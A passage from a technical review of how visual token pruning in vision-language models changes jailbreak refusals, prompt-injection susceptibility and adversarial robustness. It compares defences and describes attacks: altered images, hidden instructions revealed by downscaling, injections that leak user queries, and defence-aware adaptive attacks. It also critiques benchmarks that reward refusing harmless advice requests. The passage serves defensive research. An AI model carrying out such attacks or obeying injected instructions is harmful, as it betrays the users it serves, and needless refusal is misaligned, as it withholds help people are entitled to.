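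AdaShield is a defence that adds a written instruction telling the model to check the image for harmful content and to apologise if it finds any. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on SafeBench from 19.0% to 72.0%, far more than pruning did. Combining AdaShield with Gu's rule raised the rate to 93.8%. This result was measured only by keyword search, and AdaShield tells the model to use the kind of phrase that the search looks for. The MME score fell to 2,242 with AdaShield and to 2,200 with both.

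The team also tried attacks that alter the image itself. One of these, CAGE, targets compressed models in particular.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-VL | Measure | Full tokens | FastV | Gu's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images altered to attack Qwen2-VL | Refusals | 90–93% | Not tested | 97–99% |
| CAGE, on SafeBench | Refusals | 16.4% | 0.4% | 29.8% |
| FORCE, on MaliciousInstruct | Attack success | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
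| FORCE, on AdvBench | Attack success | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack that takes the rule into account | Attack success | 58–66% | Not tested | 12–32% |

The FORCE attack transfers altered images from one model to another. FastV blocked it as completely as Gu's rule did, although FastV had removed every refusal on SafeBench. Pruning may therefore block transferred images only because it disturbs a delicate pattern in them.

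In the last row, the attacker knows the rule and adapts the image to it, which makes the test harder. These attacks succeeded up to 32% of the time, compared with 4% to 14% for attacks that ignored the rule. Even 32% is about half the success rate against the full model. All these percentages are even numbers, which suggests that the test used only about 50 requests.

### Why other methods gave scattered results

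On Qwen2.5-VL, FastV cut refusals on SafeBench from 19% to zero and raised them on HADES from 8.49% to 29.81%. Its effect on safety doesn't show in the average harmless output rate, which only moved from 39.97% to 39.83% because a 17-point fall on SafeBench offset rises of 12 and 4 points on the other benchmarks.

FastV's effect also depended on the model. On LLaVA-OneVision it slightly *raised* SafeBench refusals, from 16.4% to 18.4%, while PyramidDrop cut them to zero.

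Gu's rule beats FastV on Qwen2.5-VL almost entirely because of SafeBench. On HADES the two methods' refuse-to-answer rates differ by about one question, and on MM-SafetyBench by 1.3 points. The comparison also favours Gu's rule, since the team tuned its layer for safety on each benchmark but left the other methods at their original settings.

### Two rules that drop tokens with little attention

Gu's rule and FastV both remove visual tokens that receive little attention, but on SafeBench Gu's rule raised refusals and FastV eliminated them. The obvious difference is that Chen and colleagues designed FastV to prune after layer 2, while Gu's rule pruned at layer 13 for this benchmark.

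Gu's team tested the effect of pruning depth by moving FastV to layers 13 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL. This raised the refuse-to-answer rate on SafeBench from 0% to 29.5%, compared with 32.5% for Gu's rule in the same experiment. Depth therefore explains most of the difference between the two methods on this benchmark.

The pruning ratio does not explain the difference in refusals. FastV deleted only a quarter of the visual tokens after layer 2 and removed every refusal, while Gu's rule deleted three quarters and raised the refusal rate. FastV's ratio follows from the token counts. Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers, and the team counts 576 visual tokens in each, or 16,128 in total. Deleting a quarter of them after layer 2 leaves exactly FastV's total of 12,384.

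The reason may be that information from the image takes several layers to reach the text tokens. *ViCA* (2026) measured how much text tokens change when they attend to the image, and found the largest changes in layers 0 and 1 and smaller ones in layers 7 to 11 and 14. *Parallel Vision Token Scheduling for Fast and Accurate Multimodal LMMs Inference* (2025) describes earlier research in which text tokens first take in information from the whole image and then from the regions relevant to the task. If Qwen2.5-VL works similarly, pruning at layer 2 can delete written words before their full meaning has reached the text tokens. By layer 13, much of that meaning has reached the text tokens, where safety training is more effective.

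This account could also explain why the best layer for HADES was so early. Each HADES image includes a part optimised to provoke compliance, and pruning that part may help if it happens before the text tokens take in its information. But on LLaVA-OneVision the best layers were 3 to 5 for all three jailbreak benchmarks, including SafeBench. Either that model processes written words in earlier layers, or the explanation is incomplete.

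The choice of text tokens matters less. When moved to the middle layers, FastV performed about as well as Gu's rule at 25% and 50% pruning, and clearly worse only at 75%. The team attributes this gap to FastV's use of only the last text token, which may be enough to identify the least relevant quarter of an image but not three quarters.

### Comparing the two studies

Pruning depth might also explain part of the disagreement with Wang's team. Four of the six selective methods in that study, TRIM, HiPrune, PruMerge and FasterVLM, prune before the language model starts. No one has tested this explanation, because these methods cannot simply be moved to layer 13.

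The base model is another untested explanation. Wang's team used only LLaVA-1.5, which Gu's team didn't test, and neither study ran the other's pruning rules. Gu's results do show that the same method can have opposite effects on two models.

Differences between benchmarks explain only part of the conflict, because the two studies also disagree on MM-SafetyBench, which both used. The selective methods in Wang's study raised attack success there by 6 to 13 points, while Gu's team found stable or slightly higher harmless output rates for every method on both models. The studies partly agree on FigStep, where all five selective methods with separate results in Wang's study raised attack success on LLaVA-1.5, and all four ordinary compression methods in Gu's study lowered refusals on Qwen2.5-VL.

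The two teams also score a misread request differently. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, and pruning makes it misread 20 that it would otherwise have carried out. Its attack success rate falls by 20 points, but Gu's harmless output rate doesn't change, because neither complying with a request nor misreading it counts as harmless. If the model instead misreads 20 that it would have refused, the attack success rate stays the same and the harmless output rate falls by 20 points.

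Attack success rates therefore make a pruned model look safer than Gu's measure does. Yet Wang's team found that pruning harmed safety using attack success rates, while Gu's team found a benefit using the stricter measure. On FigStep, where Wang's judge checked whether the answer carried out the written instruction, the difference in scoring cannot explain the conflict and may make it look smaller than it is. The scoring difference matters less on MM-SafetyBench, where Wang's judge sometimes seems to have counted vague answers as successful attacks.

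Many answers may be neither refusals nor compliance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B complied with 35.6% of FigStep requests. In Gu's test, the same model gave harmless answers to only about 20%. Unless the judges in the two tests disagree, over 40% of the answers were neither harmless nor compliant. FastV's zero on SafeBench could therefore mean that the model complied more or that it misread more requests. FastV lowered the OCRBench score only from 861 to 799, so a general loss of reading ability probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

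### Whether the model still reads the harmful text

A pruned model might refuse more often only because it can no longer read the request. Gu's examples give some reason to suspect this. In pictures of harmful instructions, the rule deleted many of the tokens that covered the writing. With 25% of tokens removed, the model explained how to make counterfeit diplomas, but with 75% removed it refused.

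But poorer reading can't explain the whole gain. The refusal named counterfeit certificates and diplomas, so the model had read at least the subject of the request. The harmless output rate also leaves out many misread requests, because misunderstanding has its own score. And with 25% pruning, refusals rose by 6.5 points while the OCRBench score barely changed. Poorer reading may still contribute at 75%, where the OCRBench score drops sharply.

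By contrast, Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, found that models complied more often with harmful text when it was degraded but still legible. The models did not comply when the text was too blurred to read.

The team's own theory fits poorly with the deletion of the writing, because those tokens carried the harmful instruction and were hardly meaningless noise. A simpler explanation is that the model identifies the subject of the request in the early layers, then loses access to the writing and has less information for carrying out the instruction.

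This would make the two studies compatible. Wang's team attributes the harm to losing background tokens, and found fewer successful attacks when it removed the foreground instead. Gu's rule may delete the harmful foreground after the model has read it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, similarly take the two studies as evidence that compression can raise or lower robustness, depending on which visual information it keeps. So far, only a few example pictures support this explanation of Gu's results. Measuring how many of the deleted tokens cover harmful writing across a whole benchmark would test it properly.

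### Refusal of harmless requests

Gu's team did not measure how often the pruned model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The stable MME score shows that it still answers ordinary questions about pictures, but these are easy to tell apart from dangerous ones. *SARSteer* (2025) shows the problem in audio models, where defences caused little unnecessary refusal on a general benchmark but much more on harmless requests that shared some content with harmful ones.

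SafeBench's choice of topics makes this gap more important. Three of its ten topics are legal opinions, financial advice and health consultation, which make up 150 of the 500 requests. The benchmark counts refusal as the right response to these requests, although many users would find a careful answer more helpful. If the extra refusals were mostly on these topics, the rule would have made the model more cautious without making it much safer.

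This check matters most when the pruning rule is combined with AdaShield. Yang and colleagues found that AdaShield alone made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse 26% of the harmless questions in MM-Vet, a test of general ability. Adding a pruning rule that increases refusals could raise that figure. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which measures unnecessary refusal in vision-language models, would be a suitable test.

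## Defences that act on individual image tokens

Gu's rule increases refusals by deleting visual tokens that match the text poorly. Four other defences act on single tokens, but they select different tokens and do different things to them. All four need access to the model's internal states, so only someone who runs the model can use them.

### Safety-Aware Pruning

Wang and colleagues designed Safety-Aware Pruning to undo the harm they had measured in pruned models. Its three steps start after an ordinary pruning method has chosen its tokens.

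The first step looks for "malicious anchors" among the tokens that pruning kept. Each visual token *v*ᵢ gets the score

$$\text{score}(v_i) = \left[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} A(t, v_i)\right] \cdot \left(1 - \cos(v_i, v_{\text{safe}})\right)$$

where *P* is the set of text tokens and *A*(*t*, *v*ᵢ) is the attention that text token *t* pays to the visual token. The vector *v*_safe is the model's internal state for a short instruction to answer safely and accurately. A token scores highly if the text attends to it strongly *and* it points away from that instruction. The ten highest-scoring tokens become the anchors.

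The second step replaces the *k* kept tokens that the pruning method ranked lowest with *k* randomly chosen discarded tokens, so the sequence stays the same length. The team sets *k* to 10% of the kept tokens, or about 14 of 144 in LLaVA-1.5. The team calls the restored tokens benign, but the method doesn't check that they are.

The third step moves attention from the anchors to the restored tokens:

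$$\hat{A}(v_i) = (1-\lambda)\,A(v_i) \;\text{ for anchors}, \qquad \hat{A}(v_j) = A(v_j) + \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{anchors}} A(v_i) \;\text{ for restored tokens}$$

With *λ* = 0.6, anchors that held 0.20 of the attention keep 0.08. The method splits the other 0.12 equally among the 14 restored tokens, a little under 0.01 each. It does this in every attention head and every layer while the model writes its answer.

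The team tested the defence on LLaVA-1.5-7B with five pruning methods, each removing 75% of the visual tokens. Attack success and utility are averages over the same benchmarks as before.

| Pruning method | Attack success | With the defence | Utility | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 62.33% | 50.19% | 63.84 | 63.45 |
| HiPrune | 59.83% | 48.58% | 63.25 | 64.25 |
| PruMerge | 61.88% | 44.78% | 61.06 | 61.20 |
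| FasterVLM | 63.22% | 47.60% | 64.28 | 63.98 |
| FitPrune | 63.14% | 48.55% | 64.26 | 62.91 |

With all its image tokens and no defence, the model complied with 54.01% of the attacks. Safety-Aware Pruning brings a pruned model's compliance back to roughly that level, or 4 to 9 points below it. This is useful and adds little latency, which rose from 55.90 to 57.19 milliseconds with TRIM, but the model still complies with nearly half of the harmful requests.

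The reduction of "up to 62%" in the abstract is a fall of 62 percentage points, from 72.02% to 10.32%, on MM-SafetyBench with FasterVLM. That result comes from a version that applies the same three steps to the text tokens as well. The version that alters only image tokens lowered the figure to 54.56%.

The text version also cut attack success on FigStep with TRIM from 62.20% to 8.20%. This is surprising because FigStep puts the harmful instruction in the picture. The accompanying text may still matter because it contains the instruction to act on what the picture shows. Or the model may become worse at following any request once the defence has disturbed the words it attends to most. The paper gives no utility scores for the text version, so it is not yet known whether the 10.32% came with a loss of utility.

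### Restoring the background or weakening the foreground

Wang's explanation for the harm of pruning is that background tokens act as a buffer. If so, putting some of them back should help. The team tested the second and third steps separately, with TRIM:

| Steps used | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | MMBench (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.87% | 62.20% | 66.92 |
| Restoring tokens only | 63.89% | 59.20% | 66.84 |
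| Shifting attention only | 53.57% | 50.40% | 63.23 |
| Both | 52.78% | 47.80% | 67.27 |

Restoring background tokens lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench by 2 points, or about ten answers, while shifting attention lowered it by 12 points. Nearly all the safety benefit comes from weakening about ten image tokens that the text attends to, and the restored tokens mainly preserve utility.

This doesn't refute the buffer explanation, because the defence restores so few tokens. TRIM discards 432 tokens and the second step returns 14 of them, about 3%. In the earlier invented example, pruning the background raised the harmful share of image attention from 0.30 to 0.75. Returning 3% of that background would lower the share only to about 0.71, whereas removing 60% of the harmful tokens' attention would lower it to 0.30. The buffer explanation therefore predicts a small effect from the second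 step and a large one from the third.

But a much simpler explanation predicts the same result. If the anchors show the weapon or the written instruction, weakening them makes the attack harder to read, whatever happens to the background. The MMBench score fell by 3.7 points when the team only shifted attention, which fits this explanation. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could restore far more background without changing the anchors, or apply the third step to an unpruned model, which has no missing buffer to replace.

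A high score also does not show that a token is "malicious", because the method picks ten anchors in every image, including harmless images. When the team raised the number to 20, attack success on FigStep fell from 47.80% to 43.40%, but the MMBench score dropped from 67.27 to 60.31. High-scoring tokens evidently carry much of the information the model needs to answer ordinary questions. The result also depends on treating each attention head separately. With attention averaged across heads, attack success on MM-SafetyBench was 67.26%, slightly higher than with no defence.

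### An external filter for comparison

The team compared its method with LLaVAGuard, the separate safety model, again using TRIM:

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.87% | 62.20% | 55.90 ms |
| LLaVAGuard | 51.59% | 49.40% | 160.09 ms |
| Safety-Aware Pruning | 52.78% | 47.80% | 57.19 ms |
| Both | 41.07% | 35.80% | 162.44 ms |

The two are about equally effective, but the filter makes the pruned model slower than the unpruned one, which takes 94.29 ms, so an operator who prunes to save time would lose the whole saving. The paper doesn't state whether these times cover a full answer. If they cover only the wait for the first word, as their size suggests, an extra 104 ms matters much less for a long reply.

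If the filter and the token defence blocked attacks independently, using both would let through about 41% of attacks on MM-SafetyBench and 38% on FigStep. The measured rates are close, at 41.07% and 35.80%. The two defences therefore seem to stop largely different attacks, which gives an operator who can run both a reason to do so.

None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence. Wang and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work, but argue that they would take substantial resources because over 100 pruning methods exist and each keeps different tokens. That argument is weak for any single service, which will usually run one method that an attacker may be able to identify.

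### SafePTR

Several of the same researchers had earlier built *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a defence for models that are not pruned for speed. They first looked for the layers at which an attack takes effect by hiding the input that carried it, either the image or the text, from a few consecutive layers at a time. Hiding it from two to four early-to-middle layers cut attack success from 67.3% to 4.2%. The most sensitive pair was layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and layers 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2.

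SafePTR, short for Safe Prune-then-Restore, works at those two layers:

1. Run the model normally up to the first sensitive layer.
2. Measure each token's distance from a safety instruction, as one minus the cosine similarity of their internal states.
3. Remove the 10% of image tokens and the 10% of text tokens that lie farthest away.
4. Run the two sensitive layers on what remains, while a parallel branch runs the same layers on everything.
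5. Use states from the parallel branch to rebuild a full-length sequence, and continue with the later layers.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the defence reduced attack success from 51.0% to 1.6% on FigStep, from 52.3% to 1.2% on six categories of MM-SafetyBench, and from 51.7% to 0.9% on JailBreakV-28K. With the safety prompt AdaShield, 12% to 14% of attacks still succeeded. The defence raised the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 30.3 to 32.3, and the time per answer from 3.52 to 3.67 seconds. Results on DeepSeek-VL2 were similar, but between 4% and 8% of attacks succeeded on MiniGPT-4.

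The abstract attributes unsafe behaviour to "less than 1%" of tokens. That figure is the share whose distance from the safety instruction exceeded a threshold, for example 0.62% for LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench. It exceeds 1% for DeepSeek-VL2. Removing tokens is a better test of which ones matter:

| Tokens removed | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 | 1,504 |
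| 2.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% | 32.1 | 1,511 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 31.8 | 1,524 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 32.3 | 1,538 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.1 | 1,402 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.6 | 1,318 |

Removing the 2.5% of tokens ranked highest by the distance score left most attacks working. If fewer than 1% of tokens caused the failures, as the abstract suggests, this should have stopped nearly all of them. Most of the improvement comes when removal increases from 2.5% to 5%. Either the attacks depend on a small minority of tokens that is still several times larger than 1%, or the distance score ranks some of the important tokens too low.

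Removing tokens without the last step, rebuilding the sequence, left attack success on FigStep at 3.8% and cut the MM-Vet score to 24.5. Rebuilding it brought MM-Vet back up to 32.3 and lowered attack success to 1.6%. Later layers can apparently process a full-length sequence without the attack returning. This suggests that the attack depends on the information text tokens take in at a particular depth, which fits the *ViCA* measurements for layers 7 to 11, although layer numbers may not correspond across models.

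Two features of the design complicate this reading. SafePTR removes text tokens as well as image tokens, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. In its equations, the safety instruction also passes through the layers alongside the user's input, so the model may partly be obeying an instruction to apologise for harmful content. Attack success was still around 40% in the 2.5% row, which suggests that the instruction alone doesn't account for most of the effect.

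The utility tests, like those for Gu's rule, do not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Deleting the tokens least similar to a safety instruction could easily make the model refuse such requests.

### Gradient Token Masking

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection through altered pixels. The attacker changes an image until the model gives an output the attacker chose, such as a fixed sentence, a false description or a leak of the user's question. The changes are often so slight that the image looks normal to a person.

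Researchers blanked out a sliding window of tokens in one adversarial image and measured how often the attack still worked. The success rate stayed the same at most window positions but fell sharply at a few narrow ones. The attack therefore depended on a small group of tokens, even though the attacker had altered the whole image.

Finding that group by trial and error would be slow. Gradient Token Masking estimates it with one forward and one backward pass through the model. The score for image token *e*ⱼ is

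$$s_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \right\rVert_2$$

where *h*₁ is the last hidden state from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The score measures how much the length of that vector would change if the token changed slightly. The method sets the top 5% of image tokens to zero, which would be 29 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, and then generates the answer.

A score based on the probability of the first word fails when the attacker's output starts with the same word as a normal answer, because that word then reveals little about the attack. In such cases, masking by first-word probability left 30.91% of attacks successful, compared with 24.55% for the hidden-state score. Both scores worked much better when the first words differed, leaving 0.91% of attacks successful.

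The paper also gives a proof that the score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the full attack objective would. The proof assumes that the direction driving the rest of the attacker's output is parallel to *h*₁. This assumption is a large part of what needs to be shown, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

| Attack | No defence | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Five injection goals, Qwen2-VL | 90.54% | 0.00% |
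| Five injection goals, Phi-3-Vision | 99.09% | 1.64% |
| Five injection goals, LLaVA-1.5 | 99.64% | 1.27% |
| Fixed sentence, altered pixels throughout | 100% | 0–5.45% |
| Fixed sentence, large moving patch | 9–48% | 3–14% |
| Jailbreaks that alter image and text (three kinds) | 31–99% | 10–25% |

Masking image tokens works best when the whole attack is in the image, and it removes less of the attack when the attacker also rewrites the text.

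Unlike Wang's team, this one tested the defence against attackers who know about it. One strategy spreads the attack over more tokens, and another applies the masking during every step of the attacker's optimisation. With the smaller of two limits on pixel changes, these strategies succeeded 4.55% and 19.09% of the time, compared with 0.91% for attacks not adapted to the defence. With the larger limit, they succeeded 26.36% and 31.82% of the time. So current attacks depend on a few tokens partly because their designers have had no reason to avoid it.

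Masking raises the average time only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, but it also lowers accuracy. The team describes "virtually no performance degradation" in the main text, yet in an appendix Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score falls from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy on tiny objects in high-resolution photographs falls from 67.62% to 61.75%. The relative MM-Vet loss is close to the one Wang's team found after removing a random 75% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, when the score fell from 36.2 to 32.1. Apparently, ordinary answers also rely on the tokens that an attack relies on.

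### Turning tokens down with DTR

Jiang and colleagues use their refusal direction to decide how much weight each visual token should have. Their method, dynamic token reweighting or DTR, multiplies each token by a factor *α* between 0 and 1 and adjusts the factors to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \frac{f(x(\alpha)) \cdot d_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert d_{\text{ref}} \rVert} + \lambda \lVert f(x) - f(x(\alpha)) \rVert_2$$

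*f* is the model's activation at the last token, *x* is the original input and *x*(*α*) is the reweighted input. The first term moves the input towards the region the model treats as harmful, and the second limits how far it moves. Jailbreak inputs move much more easily than ordinary ones, so a few optimisation steps affect them most.

DTR cut attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 80.8% to 9.1% on the hardest HADES images, and from 78.2% to 9.1% on MM-SafetyBench images that combine pictures and writing. On a related LLaVA model, recognition scores held steady but the reading score fell from 33.4 to 30.6. DTR can also delete the tokens with the lowest factors. Deleting about 20% of the tokens saved time with little change in safety, so a method can drop tokens and still raise refusals if safety guides which tokens it drops.

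Jiang and colleagues removed the weights of selected tokens as a substitute for a true adaptive attack. When they suppressed tokens with low factors, the model refused more often. When they suppressed tokens with high factors, the model often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing, because it had lost the content of the request. Both changes lower attack success, but only the first restores the behaviour safety training was meant to produce.

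### Which tokens safety depends on

| Defence | Tokens it targets | What it does | Alters text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Aware Pruning | Ten that draw attention and differ from a safety instruction | Removes 60% of their attention | In one version |
| SafePTR | The 10% least similar to a safety instruction | Hides them from two layers | Yes |
| Gradient Token Masking | The 5% with most influence on the first output state | Sets them to zero | No |
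| DTR | Those that move the input away from refusal | Scales them down or deletes them | No |

The first two defences treat background tokens differently. Safety-Aware Pruning brings them back as a buffer, whereas SafePTR may delete such tokens, since Chen's team found that several lay far from the safety instruction. Both defences lower attack success on LLaVA-1.5, so the background is probably neither purely protective nor purely harmful.

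A defence's effect depends more on what it does than on which part of the image it changes. On FigStep, where both teams measured an attack success rate of about 51% without pruning, shifting image attention left 35% to 48% of attacks successful across the five pruning methods. Shifting text attention as well left 8% to 13% successful in the two combinations tested, and SafePTR left 1.6%. DTR kept the success rate below 10% on most image-based attacks by adjusting only visual tokens, so changing text tokens isn't essential. DTR's advantage may be that it optimises directly for refusal, while the attention method relies on the assumption that weaker anchors will produce refusals.

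### When pruning for speed runs first

Of the four defences, only Wang's is designed to run after a separate pruning method. No published experiment seems to have tested SafePTR, Gradient Token Masking or DTR on a sequence already shortened by TRIM, FastV or a similar method.

Defences that remove a fixed percentage of image tokens could remove too few after pruning. Suppose 40 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens carry a harmful instruction. SafePTR removes 10%, or about 58 tokens, which is enough to cover all 40. If pruning first cuts the image to 144 tokens but keeps every harmful one, SafePTR removes only 14, and at least 26 harmful tokens survive. Gradient Token Masking would mask seven tokens instead of 29. An operator could set a fixed number of tokens instead of a percentage, but would have to measure the right number again.

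Pruning could instead remove the attack before the defence runs. If an altered image works only when five particular tokens are all present, randomly keeping a quarter of the tokens preserves all five about once in a thousand cases. Pruning by attention may preserve all five more often, because tokens that strongly influence the answer may also receive high attention scores. The sliding-window experiment shows that an attack can also survive the loss of many tokens it doesn't use. Gu's team did find that FastV blocked altered images transferred from another model, but those were jailbreaks, not injected instructions for ordinary tasks.

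Running the defence before pruning would avoid these problems, but Gradient Token Masking needs a forward and a backward pass over all the tokens, and pruning is meant to avoid even the forward pass.

### Injected instructions under compression

No published study appears to measure how token pruning or merging affects whether a model follows injected instructions. *Still There, No Longer Seen*, by Li and colleagues, lists earlier work on robustness under compression, but that work concerns wrong answers and jailbreaks. Gradient Token Masking removes tokens to stop injections, but it selects them for that purpose, so its success is only weak evidence about the effects of pruning for speed. It also addresses altered pixels, whereas many injections are ordinary text in a screenshot or document.

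The closest direct evidence comes from shrinking the image. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made 300 textured pictures containing hidden instructions that become easier to read at low resolution. They counted a success when a model reported the instruction after downscaling but not at 512 × 512 pixels. The figures are averages over GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash.

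| Size after shrinking | Pixels kept | Instruction appears only after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.6% | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 6.3% | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 19% | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 43% | 5.60% |

Compression can therefore expose an instruction that the model missed in the original image, but mainly at sizes few services would use. Keeping a quarter of the pixels, which corresponds to 75% pruning, falls between the last two rows. Some of the remaining 6% or so may only reflect variation in what a model mentions.

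The main test also asked models only to describe the image and any text in it, so it did not measure whether they would obey the hidden instruction. In a separate test with web agents, the pictures raised the share of cases in which Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden instruction from 37.33% to 67.67%. The share in which it took a relevant harmful action rose from 2.33% to 4.00%, and the same share for GPT-4o rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. If each rate covers the 300 cases, as seems likely from the percentages, these are increases of five and six cases, which could easily be chance. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) describe a similar attack that adjusts the image using the target model's replies, and they tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

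Blurring, JPEG compression and other generic image changes did not help in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where attack success was 67% to 69% with them and 68% without. A detector cut success from 61.4% to 24.3% by comparing the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejecting it if text appeared consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. The detector rejected none of 70 clean images, but it has to process ten versions of each input.

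These results don't transfer directly to token pruning. Shrinking an image makes the coarse hidden letters legible by blending neighbouring pixels. Pruning deletes some tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has no obvious way to reveal such a pattern. Pooling and merging do blend neighbours, but they blend the encoder's vectors instead of pixels, and nobody seems to have tested whether this has the same effect.

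Pruning could also matter for systems that deliberately turn text into images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as an image. The models were between 2 and 300 times more likely to follow the text. The team used this difference to build a defence called Pictionary, which converts untrusted documents and tool outputs to images before the model reads them. On a test with instructions injected into documents, it reduced attack success from 75.0% to 0.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 80.4% to 7.1% for Kimi-K2.6. But with Pictionary, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still failed in 97.8% of cases against a pool of the strongest attacks that people and automated tools could find.

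Pictionary depends on accurate reading, which pruning can damage. Even without pruning, converting tool outputs to images lowered GPT-5.4 mini's success on a programming benchmark from 66% to 56%, because one misread character can spoil an edit. Images also tend to cost more to process than the text they replace, which gives operators a reason to compress them. Stronger compression might make injected instructions illegible, but the document the user wanted read would become illegible too. When the untrusted content is already a screenshot, Pictionary offers no protection, so any effect of pruning on the model's obedience to injected instructions would affect the user directly. Neither the size nor the direction of that effect has been measured.

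## Altered images that fail only when compression is on

Compression changes some answers even on ordinary images, and an attacker can cause such changes on purpose. Several teams have made small pixel changes to images so that a model still answers correctly with all its visual tokens but wrongly after compression. A developer who tests only the full model would miss these errors.

### How noise changes which tokens survive

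Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, first tested random noise rather than a deliberate attack. They added it to images from POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, and ran LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL with pruning at the second language-model layer. The noise reduced accuracy more when pruning was on, and the loss grew as the share of visual tokens kept fell towards 10%.

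Noise could lower accuracy by damaging the tokens that survive or by changing which tokens survive. To separate these effects, the team gave the model the noisy image but made it keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean one. Accuracy returned almost to the level for clean images. The noisy tokens were evidently good enough to answer from, so most of the loss came from the change in which tokens were kept.

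Pruning turns a small change in score into the loss of a whole token. In the invented kitchen example used earlier to explain FastV, the floor token scored 0.015 and was kept, while the window token scored 0.011 and was the first to be removed. If noise lowers the floor's score by 0.003 and raises the window's by the same amount, the two tokens swap places, and the pruned model deletes the floor token instead. A model that keeps all its tokens would only move a little attention from the floor to the window.

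The deletion is also permanent. Zhang and colleagues deliberately altered images and tracked the token ranking from layer to layer. In the full model, the disturbance at layer 2 faded because later layers shifted attention back to the relevant parts of the picture. A pruned model can't recover this way because the tokens for those parts are gone. Methods that prune in several stages have the same problem, since each stage can select only from the tokens the previous one kept.

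### Attacks on the ranking

The team then built the Compression-Aware Attack (CAA), which alters an image so that compression keeps unimportant parts in place of important ones. It changes only regions that the model ranks low, so the evidence for the right answer stays in the image and the model can still use it when all tokens are kept. The attacker needs complete access to the model and must know how it compresses images.

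To measure the result, the team compares the share of accuracy that survives the attack with and without compression:

$$\text{compression sensitivity gap} = \frac{\text{full-token accuracy, altered}}{\text{full-token accuracy, clean}} - \frac{\text{compressed accuracy, altered}}{\text{compressed accuracy, clean}}$$

For example, with FastV keeping 20% of the tokens, the attack lowered LLaVA's full-token accuracy on POPE from 97.8% to 92.0%, so 94% of it survived. Compressed accuracy fell from 88.4% to 36.3%, so only 41% survived. The gap is 53 points, and it widens as pruning increases:

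| Visual tokens kept | Clean image, compressed | Altered image, full tokens | Altered image, compressed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 90.0% | 60.5% | 28.6 |
| 30% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 47.6% | 42.5 |
| 20% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 36.3% | 53.0 |
| 10% | 74.0% | 96.5% | 15.9% | 77.1 |

Across three models, three benchmarks and three pruning methods, the average gap was 47.61%. The paper's introduction compares this with 2.36% for "baseline attacks", which is the figure for random noise. Ordinary adversarial attacks usually produced a negative gap, because they did at least as much damage to the full model as to the pruned one.

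The POPE results probably overstate the effect on a normal mix of questions. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "no", so a model that couldn't see the object and always answered "no" would score about 50%, but compressed Qwen2.5-VL scored 6% under attack. LLaVA's clean accuracy of 97.8% is also well above the 87.0% that Tan and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The team may have selected mostly questions with the answer "yes", in which case a model that couldn't see the object would get nearly every answer wrong.

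In a second version of the attack, the attacker prepares the image on a different model, without access to the target model or its compression settings. The average gap on POPE was 29.97%. This version is less stealthy because it adds a heavily altered border that covers about 30% of the enlarged picture, and the full model loses 11% to 19% of its accuracy.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAGE, the attack that Gu's team used against its own pruning rule. CAGE concentrates the damage on tokens that are likely to survive compression, because standard attacks waste effort on tokens that pruning will delete. It doesn't try to protect the full-token answer. With LLaVA cut to 16 tokens, a standard attack left accuracy at 49.7%, while the same attack aimed at the 16 highest-ranked tokens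 lowered it to 44.4%. Robustness tests that use only standard attacks can therefore make a compressed model look safer than it is, even when the full model is just as vulnerable.

### Failures that only compression causes

An average gap doesn't show whether any particular error came from compression. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li and colleagues) defines a compression-specific failure one image at a time. The model must answer correctly on the clean image, both with full tokens and after compression. On the altered image, it must answer correctly with full tokens but wrongly after compression. This excludes questions the model gets wrong after compression even on the clean image, as well as attacks that succeed even with full tokens.

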